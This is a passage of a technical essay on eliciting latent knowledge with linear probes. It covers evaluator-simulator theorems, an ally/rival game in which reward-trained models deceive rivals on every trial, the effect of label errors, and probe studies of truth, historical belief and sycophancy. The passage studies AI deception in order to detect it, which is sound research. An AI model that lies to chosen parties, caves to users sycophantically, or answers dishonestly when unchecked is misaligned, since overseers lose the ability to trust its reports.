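Suppose also that this equality fails for some distribution outside $\mathcal{S}$, for example on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot. Within $\mathcal{S}$, the same policies are optimal for giving the most probable value of $Y$ and for matching $E$. An agent that tries to match $E$ everywhere is therefore fully capable in training, but on the subtle bugs it gives the engineer's wrong verdict. Friedl and colleagues call this agent an evaluation simulator, since the evaluator doesn't have to be human. If the training method is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may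 produce this one.

The theorem's conclusion follows almost immediately from that "if", which grants that both agents earn full reward and that training might return any agent that does. The formal version is still useful because it makes clear which assumption a solution would have to break. Friedl and colleagues define indifference to mean that training may return either agent "for all the developers know". The theorem therefore depends partly on what the developers don't know, and it wouldn't apply to a method they know favours honest agents.

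### How far the proof reaches a probe

Any picture of the world belongs to the network, and the probe only reads from it. To apply the theorem to probes, we can replace $x$ with the activations $a$ and call a probe honest if it follows the network's own estimate $\hat z(a)$. The argument still works because it requires only that the probe could compute two functions that agree on every training example. A linear probe can compute both only if the activations also encode what people would conclude.

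Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's picture of the world has the same variables as the world itself. This sets aside ontology mismatch, where a model describes the world using different concepts than people do. A mismatch would normally make elicitation harder, so the assumption does little to weaken a negative result. It matters more for the reassuring result that honest and true answers coincide.

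*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier truth probes on similar grounds, because their labels reflect human knowledge, which may differ from what the model holds true. For example, a label can correctly record that the city of Bissau is not in Congo without showing where the model places it. Even perfect labels therefore train a probe to follow the model's beliefs only where the model is right. The paper also objects to treating truth and falsehood as opposite ends of one direction, because some statements may be neither true nor false for the model.

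The assumption of indifference fits probes worst. In the toy case from the previous section, the activations were $a = \hat z\,u + c\,\hat h\,v$, and a probe with weights $\alpha u + \beta v$ had the score $(\alpha + c\beta)\hat z$ on every training example. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, called L2 regularisation, which here is proportional to $\alpha^2 + \beta^2$. Among all probes with the same value of $\alpha + c\beta$, the one with the smallest penalty has

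$$\beta = c\,\alpha.$$

Gradient descent reached the same ratio when it started from zero. Only one probe is now optimal, so this training method favours whichever feature is larger.

Whether that helps depends on what the researchers know about $c$, the relative size of the two features. To measure $c$, they would have to find the two directions separately, which requires examples where $\hat z$ and $\hat h$ differ. Without such examples, as far as they know, the method still favors neither feature. General evidence about which features tend to be larger in real networks could change that.

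### Allies and rivals

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports an experiment in which correct labels fit two readings and the probe learned the wrong one. In a simple game, the system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. Each prompt also sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so that neither letter always goes with the same answer.

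Some models played this way because the system prompt told them to. Others learned it from rewards. They got +1 for giving an ally a true answer and −1 for a false one, and +1.5 for deceiving a rival and −2 for telling a rival the truth. After this training, a version of Gemma-2-9B deceived the rival on every trial.

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always equal. Jayabahu calls such complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". A probe trained on ally trials to detect the truth gets exactly the same labels as a probe trained to detect the prescribed answer, so the two are one probe under two names. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Changing from one to the other swaps the positives and negatives, which turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one. An AUROC of 0.75, for example, becomes 0.25. For any probe trained on ally trials,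 therefore,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 \quad \text{on rival trials.}$$

Jayabahu checked the equation at 751 combinations of model and layer, and the largest deviation was $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, which is rounding error. The equation follows from the labels alone, so the check could only have revealed a bug.

We can't determine algebraically which of the two labels a probe will track on rival trials. The table gives the AUROC of final-layer probes for the true bit on held-out rival trials.

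| Model | Rival trials answered falsely | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, larger training steps | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

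A score of 0.006 means that the probe ranked almost every pair of rival trials backwards. The probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit perfectly from the same activations. Someone who took the first probe for a truth detector might wrongly conclude from its low score that the rewards had taught Gemma to hide or discard that bit.

The models in the last two rows learned instead to give every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, which was false about half the time. Their ally-trained probes mostly tracked the truth. This may be because the probes partly follow the answer the model is about to give. If that answer is the same on every rival trial, it can't affect how the probe ranks those trials, so the ranking depends on whatever else the probe has picked up about the true bit. We can't tell from Jayabahu's data whether the backwards probes follow the prescribed answer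 or the model's own, because the two are the same whenever the model plays correctly.

Testing on more ally trials would not have revealed the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and, for one wording, compared a probe trained on it with one trained on a reference wording. Both probes were 100 percent accurate on held-out ally trials. On the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the reference probe had an AUROC of 0.986.

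The layer mattered too. In the three Gemma runs, the ally-trained probe still worked at layer 16 of 42 but failed in the mid-twenties. A researcher could have trained a good truth probe on ally labels alone by using an earlier layer, but would have needed rival labels to find out which layers were early enough.

### What the extra labels add

The toy case shows why training on both kinds of trial works. Let $\hat h$ now stand for the prescribed answer. On a rival trial where the true bit is $-1$ and the prescribed answer is $+1$, a probe that fits the correct label must satisfy

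$$-\alpha + c\beta < 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \alpha > c\beta.$$

When $\alpha > c\beta$, the probe is right on every trial where the two readings disagree. In the toy case, one correctly labelled example of this kind is enough to separate them, but a real network has many more directions to separate.

The more often the two labels agree, the more trials researchers need to collect. If the labels agree on a fraction $\gamma$ of trials, $N$ trials contain about $(1-\gamma)N$ disagreements, and none if the labels always agree, however large $N$ is. Jayabahu calculates that getting 25 disagreements takes 100 trials at 75 percent agreement, 500 at 95 percent and 2,500 at 99 percent.

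This affects a common way of building deception probes, in which researchers give a model an honest instruction and a deceptive one and train the probe to tell them apart. They want to detect lying, but the label records which instruction the model got. If the model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and both are equally common, then

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - d_h) + d_d\big].$$

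In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied 11.8 percent of the time under the honest instruction and 68.8 percent under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5 percent of trials. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so the labels agreed completely. A perfectly obedient model is the worst subject for telling the two readings apart, because it never lies when told to be honest or tells the truth when told to lie.

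*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler case in which the labels do differ. The study trained probes on a model's activations while it did addition, first with the model's own answer as the label and then with the first digit of the correct sum, keeping the data and training procedure the same. The probes could read the correct digit in the deeper layers, even for sums the model got wrong. The paper argues that the probes were not just doing the addition themselves, since they would then have succeeded wherever they could read the numbers to be added. It does not claim that the probes found a clean representation of the correct answer.

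Jayabahu's experiment is limited to one game with one-letter answers. The probes trained on both kinds of trial also had about twice as much data (700 examples instead of roughly 350), and there was no comparison at equal size. More ally trials would only have added more of the same aliased labels, so it is hard to see how quantity alone could raise 0.006 to 1.000, but the experiment can't show how much the extra data and the second kind of trial each contributed.

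A bigger concern is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy of the prompt. Jayabahu also tried a version in which the model has to work out the bit, such as when queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer. With an instructed Gemma, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying. But no model both learned this version from rewards and deceived rivals reliably. In one run, the instructed Gemma deceived rivals on 54.5 percent of trials and answered allies correctly on 73.3 percent, and the ally-trained probe fell only to 0.374 at layer 40, so the dramatic failure has so far appeared only where the prompt states the bit.

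What people would conclude may also be less prominent in a network than the prescribed answer was in this game. A model that plays well has to compute and output the prescribed answer, so a large feature for it near the final layer is unsurprising. A network that predicts camera footage may have no comparable need to represent an onlooker's opinion. The experiment does show that an ordinary regularised probe on a real network can learn the wrong reading from labels that contain no errors.

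The remedy is also unavailable in the case that matters most. Rival trials are easy to label because the experimenter chose the bit. The SmartVault equivalent would be an undetectable theft labelled "stolen", and nobody who relies on the footage can supply such an example. Jayabahu similarly notes that if nobody has yet caught a deceptive model lying, someone monitoring it may have no labelled lies to train on.

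### When people make mistakes

So far every label has been correct. Suppose now that people label 10,000 scenes from the SmartVault and get 200 wrong. The effect on a probe depends on the kind of mistake. The errors might be random, with a labeller sometimes pressing the wrong key for reasons unrelated to the scene. But if the labeller marks "present" every time a photograph covers the lens, the errors are systematic, and a probe can learn them because they recur under recognisable conditions.

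This distinction is relative to what the probe can read. If labellers make more slips late in the evening, someone with the timesheets could predict those slips, but a probe that sees only activations from the scene can't. Friedl and colleagues likewise define a learnable mistake from the agent's point of view. The evaluator makes one if, for some training distribution $\sigma$,

$$\arg\max_y P_\sigma(E = y \mid x) \neq \arg\max_y P_\sigma(Y = y \mid x),$$

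so that the agent's best guess about the verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest. The proof is short. The reward is highest when the answer matches the verdict, so a capable agent gives the verdict even where it has a better guess about the truth. Unlike Theorem 5.2, this result doesn't need the assumption of indifference, because the honest agent now earns less reward.

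For a probe we can calculate the difference in training loss. The cross-entropy loss on one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to the label, and its unit is the nat. Suppose the direct translator is always right about the diamond and has learned that labels are wrong 2 percent of the time. Its best policy is to give 98 percent probability to the label that matches the truth. Its average loss is then

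$$-0.98 \ln 0.98 - 0.02 \ln 0.02 \approx 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098$$

nats per example, or 980 nats over the whole training set. A direct translator that hasn't learned to allow for wrong labels does worse. If it gives 99.99 percent probability to the truth each time, every wrong label costs it $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats, for a total of about 1,843.

The human simulator's loss depends on whether the mistakes are learnable. If they are, it predicts all 10,000 labels correctly, and at 99.99 percent confidence its total loss is about 1 nat. If the mistakes are unpredictable, such as someone pressing the wrong key, a model of human reasoning doesn't help predict them. The simulator's loss is then lowest at 98 percent confidence, where it equals the direct translator's 980 nats. The table gives the total loss, in nats, for different numbers of mistakes.

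| Mistakes in 10,000 labels | Direct translator | Human simulator, learnable mistakes | Human simulator, unpredictable mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 144 | 1 | 144 |
| 200 | 980 | 1 | 980 |

One way to choose between explanations is to pick whichever gives the shortest description of the rule and the data together. With 200 learnable mistakes, the gap of 979 nats is large enough that this measure would favor the human simulator even if its rule took about 1,400 bits more to write down. Collecting more labels of the same kind widens the gap in proportion to the number of examples.

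Repeated labelling corrects most random slips but not mistakes that all the labellers share. If three people label each scene independently, and each slips at random in 2 percent of scenes, a majority vote is wrong in about 12 scenes out of 10,000. If all three mistake a photograph for a diamond, the majority is wrong in the same 200 scenes as before.

Random mistakes are harmless to the choice between the two readings only if the probe doesn't memorise them. Large networks do memorise wrong labels. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) tests its detection method on networks that had fitted 99 to 100 percent of theirs. A linear probe is much smaller, but activation vectors in language models often have thousands of entries, so with only a few hundred training examples it can usually fit any set of labels exactly, including the mistakes, unless regularisation or early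 stopping prevents it.

### Copying some mistakes or copying the person

A third kind of probe would also fit systematically wrong labels. It would usually follow the model's internal representation and copy people's answers only under the conditions that fooled them in training. Suppose people always mark "present" when the room is full of fog, and the model has a feature for fog. A probe can put a large weight on that feature and output "present" in fog, while following the model's representation in clear air. Such a probe would still help catch many thefts that people can't detect.

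Theorem 5.1 doesn't rule this out. Friedl and colleagues describe the dishonest agent as the evaluation simulator, but their proof shows only that the agent copies the evaluator's mistakes on a training distribution. Its behaviour on other distributions depends on how it generalises.

A simple probe has less room for exceptions. In the toy case there are only two features, and a learnable mistake is an undetectable theft ($\hat z = -1$, $\hat h = +1$) with the label "present". To fit it, the probe needs

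$$-\alpha + c\beta > 0, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c\beta > \alpha.$$

This reverses the inequality from the rival trials. A probe that fits even one such mistake will output "present" for every undetectable theft. Being linear makes it hard for a probe to imitate a person from scratch, and it also makes it hard for the probe to confine a mistake to the cases where it occurred. But regularisation may leave a few mistakes unfitted when fitting them would take large weights, so one bad label won't necessarily decide the outcome in practice.

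Cross-entropy training is also sensitive to errors that the theorem doesn't cover. If people are wrong in 30 percent of foggy scenes, and nobody can predict which ones, the true answer is still the best guess of their label. Friedl and colleagues would not count that as a learnable mistake. But a probe lowers its loss by giving the true answer only 70 percent probability in fog, so its score reflects how reliable people are as well as what the network has computed. This could worsen the probe's ranking of scenes across clear and foggy days even if all its yes/no answers were right.

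### How many mistakes are too many?

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues treat mistaken labels as the lesser problem. They think researchers first need a method that favours the direct translator when the losses are equal, because training could find the human simulator even with perfect labels. Such a method would probably tolerate some mistakes too. With one learnable mistake in 10,000 labels, the direct translator is only about 9 nats behind, and even a modest preference for it could outweigh that. With 200 mistakes in the same number of labels, the preference would have to be about a hundred times as strong, measured in nats.

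They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had earlier written about essentially the same problem, put more weight on the data. He seemed tentatively hopeful about current machine learning but expected trouble with very powerful systems, because the best possible predictor of the labels will always take account of the person who gives them. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people can make systematic errors rare enough.

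The appendix gives a rough target for the error rate. If 10,000 labels are enough to train the direct translator, a rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be safe, because the training set would then probably contain no errors. At exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of an error-free set is about 37 percent, and at 1 in 100,000 it is about 90 percent. The 2 percent rate in the example above is 200 times the limit, although only systematic errors count toward that limit. A probe that learns from fewer examples can tolerate a higher rate. However, Christiano and colleagues warn that methods for learning faster may also favour the human simulator, and they suspect that the hardest cases will need a lot of data.

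Another suggestion is to make the loss more forgiving. An answer would count as wrong only if people are confident that some alternative is better, so honest answers on doubtful scenes would add nothing to the loss. Suppose the labellers skip 1,000 doubtful scenes, which contain 190 of the 200 mistakes. The remaining 9,000 labels contain 10 mistakes, and the direct translator's loss falls from 980 nats to about 78. An AI critic could increase the benefit by pointing out how a judgement might be wrong, so that people withhold more of their bad labels. Researchers could also look for the few examples that most influence the probe's later answers and either discard them or relabel them much more carefully.

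All of this works best when people suspect they might be wrong. A person looking at a good photograph of a diamond would confidently give the wrong label unless the critic noticed the photograph. Christiano and colleagues expect a capable AI to notice such mistakes fairly easily, because a system that can predict both the truth and people's judgements must have a clear model of how people reason. But they add that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make people doubt anything, so the critic would have to be trustworthy too.

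The danger that systematic mistakes pose for a linear probe also depends on the network. The probe can copy a mistake only if the activations contain either people's mistaken conclusion or the conditions that lead to it. If they contain neither, the probe can't predict the mistake, and 200 photographs that fooled every labeller favour the human simulator no more than 200 accidental mislabellings would.

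## Does a language model carry human opinion in a form a simple probe can read?

A linear probe seems far too weak to simulate a person, because it only computes a weighted sum, which cannot interpret a video or consider whether someone has put a photograph in front of the camera. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a human simulator seems to need a description of how people model the world, as well as a lot of computation similar to theirs. A few thousand weights are too few to encode that description or carry out that computation.

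A simple probe can read a human conclusion if the network has already computed it. The LessWrong post *clarifying what elk is trying to achieve* mentions in an aside that the predictor may encode what humans think, and that this may be easier to translate than the true state of the world.

Representing what people believe helps a language model predict what they write, because their writing depends on their beliefs. For example, a model can better continue a letter by a Victorian naturalist if it represents what Victorian naturalists thought. A network that predicts camera footage may have little use for a representation of human beliefs.

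### Standing in for a person

A probe can also imitate people's conclusions when the model has no feature for human opinion. Suppose the activations encode two facts about the footage in the SmartVault. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the picture shows a diamond and $-1$ otherwise, and let $t$ be 1 if there are visible signs of tampering, such as a strip of tape, and 0 otherwise. A linear probe can compute the score $s - 2t$ and output "present" when it is positive.

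| Scene | $s$ | $t$ | Score | Probe | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | +1 | 0 | +1 | present | present |
| Empty pedestal | −1 | 0 | −1 | stolen | stolen |
| Photograph with visible tape | +1 | 1 | −1 | stolen | stolen |
| Undetectable photograph | +1 | 0 | +1 | present | present |

The probe agrees with the person in every row, including the last, where both are wrong. Training scenes with clumsy tampering would rule out a cruder probe that used only $s$, because it would fail on the photograph with visible tape, but they would not rule out $s - 2t$, which fits those scenes perfectly.

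A linear probe can imitate a person well if that person's judgement roughly amounts to adding up clues. But people notice some clues only in combination, such as a shadow that looks wrong only when the lights are on, and a weighted sum can't capture such a combination unless the network has already computed it. Linear probes failed on Othello's black/white labels for the same reason. A linear probe can therefore be a poor imitation of a person who reasons carefully, unless the network has a feature for the result of that reasoning.

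A probe can also track a stand-in that has nothing to do with opinion. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a language model's first answer to a question was correct, then froze the probe and continued the conversation. Qwen2.5-7B answered 80 trivia questions wrong both times it was asked, and the probe's score rose on 79 of them. The score also rose when the model switched to the right answer and fell when it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. Tran concludes that the score tracks the answer the model keeps. The result held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and had some support on Llama-3-8B, but did not hold on four other models.

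### What the weak probe changes

In the original argument, the human simulator does its own reasoning, so the breaker can propose it as a counterexample for any predictor. A linear probe can only add up what the network already represents, so the breaker also has to claim that the network represents the human conclusion, or clues that add up to it, at the layer the probe reads. Some networks won't represent either. Researchers can look for these features in a network, but they can't easily check in advance what a large reporter might learn to compute.

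Making the probe weaker can also exclude the direct translator. Christiano and colleagues imagine a network that keeps a point-by-point record of space, and a weak probe couldn't search that record for the diamond. It could report the diamond only if the network had already summarised the result as something like "diamond in room", and a network with very different concepts might never do so.

Human opinion may become readable in a model's computation before the truth does. Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and who will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still unsettled. They use this case against a proposal that rewards reporters for answering from early parts of the predictor's computation. Similarly,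 a probe on an early layer might detect what people will believe but not whether the diamond is safe.

### What people used to believe

Researchers can look for opinion and truth separately in a real model by using statements that people once accepted and now reject. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses 15 characters: ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, another language model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). One era-believed statement for Darwin is that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

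Both sets are false today, so a probe for truth alone should not be able to distinguish them. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a linear probe that distinguished them with 95.2 percent accuracy. They then compared its weights with those of a truth probe they had trained on 1,600 statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was −0.003. They estimate that two random directions would give about 0.023, so the probes had essentially unrelated weights.

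A cosine near zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, recommend a version that takes this into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights of two probes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. For example, take activations with two uncorrelated entries, one with variance 100 and the other with variance 1, and probes with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -\tfrac{1}{3})$. The ordinary cosine is exactly 0, since $1 \times 1 - 3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$. The adjusted one is

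$$\frac{100 - 1}{\sqrt{109}\,\sqrt{100.11}} \approx 0.95.$$

The two probes' weights are at right angles, but the probes would rank most examples almost identically. In Ying and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary cosine explained 56 percent of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on another, and the adjusted cosine explained 98 percent. Sturgeon and colleagues standardised each activation before training their probes, which evens out the variances of the individual entries but doesn't remove correlations between them.

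The truth probe's scores are better evidence. The probe gave an average of +0.41 to true statements the character would have accepted, −1.10 to era-believed falsehoods, and −0.97 to era-false statements, which the character would have rejected. If the probe had partly tracked the character's endorsement, the era-believed falsehoods should have scored higher than the rejected ones, but they scored slightly lower.

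The 95.2 percent accuracy is harder to interpret. The era-believed statements were written to instructions asking for superseded theories and common misconceptions of the time, and the era-false statements to instructions asking for things such as invented historical events and errors that had already been debunked. A probe could separate the two by detecting what sounds like an old scientific theory, even if the model doesn't represent what Darwin would have thought of it. A classifier given only the wording, like those Garg uses as a baseline, would show how much of the accuracy such cues could explain.

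Sturgeon and colleagues also raise doubts about the truth probe. It might track how coherent or likely a statement is, and because it was trained on plain factual claims, it may detect something other than truth in falsehoods that sound plausible. It was also trained on raw text, while the role-play experiments use a chat format. On true and false statements in that format, its AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B but at chance at layers 24 to 30.

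Training a model to play a character can change its stated opinions a lot while barely changing how a truth probe scores them. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 300 answers in each character's voice, after which it answered 98.4 percent of questions about its identity in character. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, statements believed in the character's era rose by only 0.05. When the researchers had the model assert one of these statements and then challenged it, it stood by the claim 14.2 percent of the time. They also tested a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook, then on the model's own descriptions of itself in that role. This raised the score by 0.124 and the rate of standing firm to 62.3 percent, so how much a role affects the probe's score depends partly on the training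 method.

A more basic limit is that the truth probe's labels come from what people accept today. The probe rejects the aether, but a human simulator for present-day people would give the same scores. The study can therefore separate past opinion from present opinion, but not present opinion from the model's own account, because every statement has a label that present-day people agree on. The second distinction is the one that matters for a probe trained by present-day labellers. Past opinion is still a useful test case because it is human belief with known errors.

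### What the user expects

Ying and colleagues separated truth from expectation in the same model, Llama-3.3-70B, by changing the instruction instead of the statements. They took true and false statements from an earlier dataset and put the request "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world" before each one. Because the user now expects falsehoods, the resulting dataset, which they call "expectation-inverted", labels false statements as fitting the expectation and true ones as violating it.

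They also made ordinary datasets of definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. In these datasets, the true statements are also the ones the user expects. The table gives the AUROC that three ideal probes would get on both types of data, then the AUROC of the real probes.

| Probe | Ordinary statements | Expectation-inverted statements |
|---|---|---|
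| Ideal, follows truth | 1 | 0 |
| Ideal, follows falsehood | 0 | 1 |
| Ideal, follows what the user expects | 1 | 1 |
| Trained on one ordinary type | above 0.95 on its own type | about 0.55 |
| Trained on expectation-inverted statements | about 0.28 | above 0.95 |
| Trained on all datasets together | high | high |

The probes trained on ordinary statements followed neither the user's expectation, which would have given a score near 1, nor truth, which would have given a score near 0. Whatever they learned mostly stopped working under the dishonest instruction. The probe trained on expectation-inverted statements did worse than chance on ordinary ones, so it had learned something closer to falsehood than to expectation.

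The last row is the most informative. Let $z$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $k$ be $+1$ under an ordinary instruction and $-1$ under the dishonest one. The label is the product $zk$, just as the colour of an Othello disc was the product of whose disc and whose turn it was. No linear probe can compute this product from separate features for $z$ and $k$. Since a linear probe trained on everything did well, the network must have combined the two. It might have a feature for "this is what the user expects", or represent truth along one direction under ordinary instructions and another under the dishonest one, so that a probe can weight them differently. The poor transfer between datasets fits the second explanation well, but the scores alone don't rule out the first.

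Ying and colleagues interpret the result as evidence that directions fall on a spectrum, from those that work for many kinds of truth to those that work for only one. After removing the most general directions from the activations, they could still train probes that did well on one kind and were near chance on the rest. They say the joint probe finds a general truth direction. That description could mislead people trying to elicit knowledge, because the probe succeeds on expectation-inverted statements by scoring falsehoods above truths. To learn whether such a statement was true, someone would have to know what the user had asked for and flip the probe's answer.

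Another of their datasets comes closer to a disagreement between a person and a model. The researchers first asked a model science and mathematics questions with no other context and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a user who claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics from Berkeley, and stated a preferred answer. They labelled a response sycophantic lying if the model switched from its first answer to the user's. The comparison cases had the same question and biography, but the user preferred a different answer and the model kept its own.

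A probe trained on these cases separated them with an AUROC above 0.95, so the activations contain information about when the model is giving way to a user. Probes trained on ordinary statements, excluding ethical ones, reached only 0.62, compared with 0.74 on the base model, before it was trained as a chat assistant. Ying and colleagues conclude that chat training pushes sycophancy further from other kinds of falsehood in the model's activations. The labels compare the model's answer with its own earlier one, so they don't depend on whether people know the right answer. This method assumes that the model believed its first answer.

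### A character who missed the swap

Researchers have also looked for representations of what a character in a story believes, a position close to the SmartVault owner's. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B stories such as one in which a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker secretly swaps it for almond milk. If Noor misses the swap, "the pitcher contains oat milk" is true according to her and false according to the reader. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes for both views on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Probes on many heads could predict the reader's view. Most did no better than chance on Noor's, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers predicted hers with over 80 percent accuracy. Adding a direction for "true for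 the character, false for the reader" to the model's activations raised its accuracy on questions about mistaken beliefs from 33 to 66 percent, but lowered its accuracy on correct beliefs from 95 to 85 percent. A random direction left accuracy on mistaken beliefs at 33 percent. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) finds linear encodings of a character's beliefs in models that process video as well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that representations of other people's beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning but, unlike those of the reader's view, shift with small changes to the prompt.

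### Does a truth probe find a belief at all?

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that probes like these find beliefs. In a 2024 article in *Philosophical Studies*, they argue that a probe learns to predict labels, and that researchers can only use statements whose labels they are sure of. For those statements, truth coincides or nearly coincides with other properties, such as being commonly believed or appearing in many textbooks. A probe that detected one of these properties would do as well as a truth probe, and might do better if some labels were wrong.

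They add that a probe's output of 0.9 doesn't mean the model is 90 percent confident. Training penalises the probe, not the model, for these probabilities, so the number may reflect only how the probe has learned to lower its loss, and the probe could work well even on a model that has no beliefs.

Their experiments support the worry. Using LLaMA 30B, they trained probes on statements from several subjects and tested them on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Most of the probes did worse than chance. Adding negated statements about companies to the training set improved results on negated scientific facts less than they expected.

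Later evidence answers part of this. Garg finds that wording alone predicts truth at close to chance on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. When Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and their negations, then tested them on negated Spanish–English translations, accuracy was 96 percent on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 99 percent on the 70-billion one. A wording-only classifier got 50 percent. Ying and colleagues also argue that a probe's failure to transfer doesn't prove that no general representation exists, since a probe trained on one kind of statement may miss it. Their jointly trained probe worked across all their datasets.

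The best reply to the doubt about belief is that telling true from false may help a language model predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann make this argument themselves, against people who say that a system that only predicts words can't have beliefs. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make money. They consider it largely an empirical question whether telling true from false does help a model with prediction.

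Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way a language model can come to encode truth linearly. They trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear with other true ones and false statements with other false ones. In such text, identifying an early statement as false helps predict the later ones. The transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. They report a similar pattern in pretrained language models.

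This makes it plausible that truth probes find a feature that helps the model predict text, but it doesn't show that the feature tracks truth rather than opinion. In real text, statements appear together because the same writer believes them, so a mistake shared by every well-informed writer would appear alongside truths. A model could lower its loss by grouping that mistake with the truths. The mechanism would then produce a feature for what reliable writers assert, which matches the truth only where those writers are right.

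There is also some evidence that these representations affect behaviour, as beliefs should. Sturgeon and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models stood by a claim about 7 percent of the time when its truth score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27 percent of the time when it was one standard deviation above. The relationship was weak but consistent. Ying and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B's activations along different truth directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the directions specific to one kind of truth made the correct answer more likely relative to a wrong one, but the general direction made it slightly less likely. The general direction is the most attractive one for a truth detector, but this result suggests it may have little to do with how the model answers. Neither study settles whether models have beliefs in the full sense, but a probe for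 latent knowledge may need only a representation that the model uses and that is accurate where people are wrong.

### Why separate directions don't decide the matter

If truth and opinion are both linearly readable, a simple probe can follow either one, depending on its weights. With the right labels, it could learn to follow the truth, as Jayabahu's probes did once they were also trained on rival trials.

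We can't infer from this separation which direction a probe will follow when its labels fit both. In the earlier toy case, the two directions were exactly perpendicular, and gradient descent still produced a human simulator whenever the opinion feature was the larger one ($c > 1$). A cosine of −0.003 doesn't measure $c$. Neither does an accuracy of 95.2 percent, because a probe can read a small feature very accurately if there is little noise along its direction. Zhu and colleagues found the reader's view in many more heads than the character's, but the number of heads doesn't measure the size of a feature either.

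Sturgeon and colleagues' statements could support a more direct test. Besides the two sets of falsehoods, they include truths the character would have accepted and truths the character would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. A researcher could train a probe only on accepted truths and rejected falsehoods, where truth and the character's opinion always agree, and then see how it scores accepted falsehoods and rejected truths. The topics would need careful matching, and the opinions would be those of historical characters rather than living people, but the labels would be known for both the training and test statements.

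## Does training on questions people can settle carry over to questions they cannot?

The simplest way to keep people's mistakes out of a probe is to label only the questions they are sure about. For the hospital's drug-ordering software, reviewers could label changes with obvious effects, such as one that deletes the allergy warnings and one that only enlarges a font. The probe would learn from those labels, then score the changes nobody can follow. This relies on easy-to-hard generalisation. The network might represent "this will harm patients" the same way whether the harm is obvious or obscure, in which case a direction learned from the obvious cases would also work for the obscure ones.

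Between training and use, the questions get harder, and the model may also stop answering honestly once people can no longer check its answers. A probe can still work after one of these changes but fail after the other. For example, a probe that detects what the model is about to say will do well on hard questions as long as the model answers them honestly, and will fail when it doesn't.

### Difficult and deceptive questions

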